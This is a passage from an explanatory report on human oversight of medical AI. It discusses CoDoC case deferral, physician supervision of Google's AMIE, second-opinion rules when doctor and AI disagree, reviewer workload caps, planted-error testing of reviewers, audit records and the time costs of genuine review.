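4. If the AI has been more accurate at that score, CoDoC accepts its answer. Otherwise, a clinician reads the image.

Suppose the AI was wrong in 1% of past cases with scores below 0.1, and clinicians were wrong in 3% of them. CoDoC would then accept the AI's answer for new cases in that range. If the AI was wrong in 40% of past cases with scores around 0.5 and clinicians were wrong in 15%, CoDoC would send new cases with similar scores to a clinician.

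On past UK mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual reading by two radiologists, without missing more cancers. It also reduced clinicians' workload by about two-thirds. With chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false positives for three of the five AI products tested. A similar system described in *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reduced the need for radiologists to assess liver scarring by 74% to 92%. Dividing cases between radiologists and a model makes sense when each is better at different cases, and in this study radiologists were better at diagnosing severe scarring and the model was better at diagnosing early scarring.

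CoDoC has been tested only on past cases. A radiologist who receives only the difficult third of cases may read them better because there is more time for each, or worse because there are no easy cases in between. CoDoC also relies on the AI's score, which can indicate high confidence in a wrong answer when a scan comes from an unfamiliar machine. *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers’ Quality Assurance Approaches for AI* describes software that compares each new case with the AI's training data and sends unfamiliar ones for manual reading. This check should run before CoDoC.

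When CoDoC accepts the AI's answer, no clinician reviews the case. The hospital therefore has to take responsibility for these cases and audit them as it would with autonomous AI.

### AMIE under a physician's oversight

An AI can also interview the patient and draft a plan for a physician to approve later. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this with AMIE, Google's conversational medical AI. AMIE used text chat to question actors playing patients, but was not supposed to give them a diagnosis or advice. It then wrote a medical note and a message to the patient.

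The supervising physician saw the full transcript, the note and the draft message side by side on the screen. The physician could edit the note and the message, then send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. For comparison, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and early-career doctors interviewed the same actors under the same restrictions. The supervisors did not know who had done each interview.

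Across 60 scenarios, supervisors sent AMIE's message, with or without edits, 93% of the time. Independent physicians rated the combined result of AMIE's work and the supervisor's review as good in 68% of scenarios, compared with 43% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 35% for the early-career doctors. Supervisors spent about 40% less time reviewing AMIE's work than physicians in an earlier study spent on complete consultations by text.

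The supervisors thought that about 40% of the note's sections needed changes that were probably clinically relevant. But according to the independent physicians, editing improved AMIE's diagnoses in only about four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. The raters also often thought that supervisors had not edited the notes appropriately. So AMIE and the supervisors did well together mainly because AMIE's draft was good, and the review added little to the diagnosis.

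The review may still have prevented harm in ways these ratings miss, such as by sending a patient to hospital sooner. The comparison groups were working in an unfamiliar way, and Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that this probably made them look worse than they are. The time saving does not come from a direct comparison either, because different physicians took part in the earlier study.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial of AMIE with more favourable results for oversight. General cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of AMIE's responses, and usually identified them when they oversaw its work. But if the count relies only on the cardiologists' own reports, it omits any fabrication they all missed.

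### Calling a second doctor when the doctor and the AI disagree

*Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) proposes a "rule of disagreement". Under this rule, the doctor can proceed if the AI confirms their diagnosis, but a second doctor must give an opinion if the AI contradicts it.

Kempt and Nagel argue that doctors resolve disagreements by exchanging reasons, which an AI cannot do in the same way. In their analogy, a doctor asks a trusted colleague for a second opinion, and the colleague disagrees but dies before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel think the first doctor should not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, however good the colleague's record, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it.

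The rule requires much less work from doctors than having two of them review every patient. If the doctor and the AI disagree on 50 of 1,000 cases, the second doctor reviews 50 cases instead of 1,000. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, an AI and one person read photographs of the eye, and an arbitrator settled disagreements. In some settings, this was about as accurate as using two human readers and took much less human work.

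Simpler rules for settling disagreements have serious drawbacks. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* reports a simulation using chest X-rays read separately by an AI and an emergency physician. Counting an X-ray as abnormal if either reader flagged it caught 90% of abnormalities but raised the false-alarm rate among normal findings from 3% with the AI alone to 10%. Requiring both to flag it almost eliminated false alarms but caught only 45% of abnormalities.

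As the Stockholm head scans showed, the rule misses errors that the doctor and the AI share. Doctors could also look at the AI's answer first and fit their own diagnosis to it, because disagreeing means finding a colleague and waiting. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel acknowledge this risk and suggest software that responds only after the doctor has given a diagnosis. Giving the second doctor both diagnoses without revealing which one is the AI's would also help.

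### Thirty-six seconds a case

None of these designs works if reviewers don't have enough time. Suppose an AI produces 100 cases an hour and a proper review takes three minutes. The reviews take 300 minutes, so the hospital needs five reviewers working without a break, or six if each gets ten minutes' rest an hour. A single reviewer could check 20 cases properly and ignore the other 80, or spend 36 seconds on each of the 100.

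A cap of 20 cases per reviewer per hour makes a shortage of reviewers visible. If 100 cases arrive each hour and there is one reviewer, 80 join the queue every hour, and managers have to hire more staff, slow the AI down or openly let some outputs through without review. Without a cap, the reviewer makes up for the shortage by working faster. A system like CoDoC could reduce the need for staff. If it sent only 34 of the 100 cases to a clinician, two reviewers would be enough.

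A cap on cases doesn't prevent fatigue during a long shift. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to notice when their attention is slipping, and giving them work that preserves their skills. For example, a radiologist might spend one morning a week reading scans without AI.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A hospital can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by adding cases with known answers to their normal work. Airports do something similar when software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Planted errors could also keep reviewers alert when real errors are rare.

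The test cases should include correct outputs as well, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error. The errors should be ones the AI has actually made, since invented ones may be easier to spot. All the test cases should be copies of old cases, kept separate from live patient records, so that nobody receives treatment because of a test.

Even 50 planted errors give only a rough estimate of one reviewer's catch rate. A reviewer who catches 20 of them has a measured rate of 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%. At three planted errors a day, reaching 50 would take more than three weeks. Hospitals should therefore pool results across reviewers before drawing conclusions, and use them first to judge the workflow, because disciplining one reviewer won't fix an error that most reviewers miss.

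### What each record can prove after a patient is harmed

Hospitals often record when a clinician overrides the AI, but not why a clinician agrees with it. Fuller records can help establish who could have prevented an injury, though each type of record has limits.

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician's first judgment, with the time | Whether the clinician had the right answer before seeing the AI's | Whether the AI caused any change |
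| The AI's output, its software version and when it appeared | What was on the screen and when | Whether the clinician read it |
| Files opened and time spent | That the clinician never opened the scan, or closed it after 36 seconds | Whether the clinician was paying attention |
| Reasons for agreeing or overriding | What the clinician gave as the basis at the time | Whether that was the real reason |
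| Results on planted errors | How often reviewers caught known errors before the injury | Whether they should have caught this one |
| Staff numbers and cases per hour | How much time the hospital allowed | Whether more time would have prevented the injury |

The last two records are mainly evidence about the hospital. If a radiologist missed a bleed during a 36-second review, the staffing record could show that nobody on that shift had more time for each review. Without that record, a court might see only that the radiologist signed off.

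Many systems ask clinicians to explain only their overrides, which pushes them to agree. If a reviewer has 36 seconds per case and an explanation takes 30 seconds to type, each override takes most of the time available for another patient. A patient's lawyer can also attack the explanation, whereas a clinician who agrees leaves only a record of a click. A fairer system would ask for a brief reason with the first judgment, before the clinician knows whether the AI agrees, so that the work is the same either way.

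Clinicians' reasons for agreeing with the AI can also show how it influences them. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists recorded why they had changed their assessment of a mammogram after seeing the AI's output. When they changed the category, they were fairly evenly split between saying that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, saying that they trusted it more than themselves, and giving another or unclear reason. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. A log of final answers would not show whether a trainee had looked at the image again or deferred to the AI. Self-reported reasons are imperfect, however, since the knee clinicians denied being misled when they had been.

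### Testing the whole arrangement locally

Before relying on an AI, a hospital needs to test it with its own patients and clinicians. *Towards Accountable AI in Eye Disease Diagnosis* measured the accuracy and speed of 24 clinicians with and without AI over four rounds, then refined the AI with about 40,000 more images and tested it on patients in Singapore. A hospital could run a much smaller version of this study on a few hundred old cases, and repeat it whenever the developer updates the software.

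Monitoring should continue afterwards. If clinicians start to agree with the AI more often, planted errors can help show whether the AI has improved or the clinicians have stopped checking. Hospitals should also follow up patients whom the AI and the clinician both cleared. Researchers rarely measure what later happens to patients. Only four of the 26 treatment studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed defined effectiveness by patients' clinical outcomes.

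### Five signs that a review is real

The table below is a synthesis. None of the sources proposes these five signs together, and no trial has shown that hospitals with all five harm fewer patients.

| Sign | What an inspector could check | Sources for the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Cases per reviewer per hour, compared with how long a careful review takes | Saadeh and colleagues; the commentary summarised by Duke Health |
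| Information | Whether reviewers can open the original scan or transcript, and know the AI's local error rate | Vedadi and colleagues; the FDA's guidance on decision-support software |
| Authority to refuse | Whether a reviewer can reject an output without a manager's permission | The EU's AI Act; the commentary summarised by Duke Health |
| A measured catch rate | Results on errors with known answers, including correct outputs wrongly rejected | Strong and colleagues, who found that researchers rarely test safety; Mitchell and colleagues, who argue that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable |
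| No penalty for justified overrides | Whether overriding takes more paperwork, or counts against a reviewer's targets or pay | The AMA's November policy; California's vetoed AB 2575 |

An override counts as justified here if a careful clinician could have made it with the information available at the time, even if the AI turned out to be right. Protecting only overrides that turn out to be correct would not help much, because clinicians cannot know in advance which ones will be.

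The time requirement is the easiest to check and perhaps the most revealing. Saadeh and colleagues argue that if nobody could assess the basis of a recommendation in a reasonable clinical time, the software is replacing the clinician's decision, whatever the vendor calls it. But a reviewer with enough time, information and authority can still miss most errors, as AMIE's supervisors might have, so only the catch rate directly measures whether the review works.

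### Whether real review costs more than the AI saves

These review measures could use up the time that the AI was supposed to save. But if doctors need five minutes per case without AI and three minutes to review a case with it, they still save 200 minutes over 100 cases.

If having the doctor judge each case before seeing the AI's output adds 92 seconds per case, as in Everett and colleagues' trial, it takes up 153 of the 200 minutes saved. Five planted cases take another 15 minutes. If the doctor and the AI disagree on ten cases and a second doctor spends three minutes on each, that takes another 30. This leaves a saving of two minutes, not counting what the hospital pays for the software.

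Most of the 440 minutes the hospital would appear to save with 36-second reviews comes from not checking the AI's outputs, which leaves patients exposed to its errors. If an AI is affordable only without proper review, the hospital can decline to buy it, or seek permission to use it without review and openly accept responsibility for the results. Keeping a reviewer who has no time to check the outputs hides the fact that the hospital is using the AI without proper review.

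The objection is also weaker when the existing process already takes a lot of clinicians' time. In the MASAI trial, for example, AI saved radiologists time because many mammograms no longer needed a second reader. A hospital can also save time by reserving the slowest checks for cases where errors are common or serious. An AI that saves no time may still be worth buying if it improves diagnoses.

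The objection is strongest where there are too few doctors to review the AI's outputs. Kempt and Nagel accept that their rule assumes a doctor is available. They think the need to provide care outweighs the concern about who is responsible for a misdiagnosis if there is no doctor and laypeople can use the AI safely enough.
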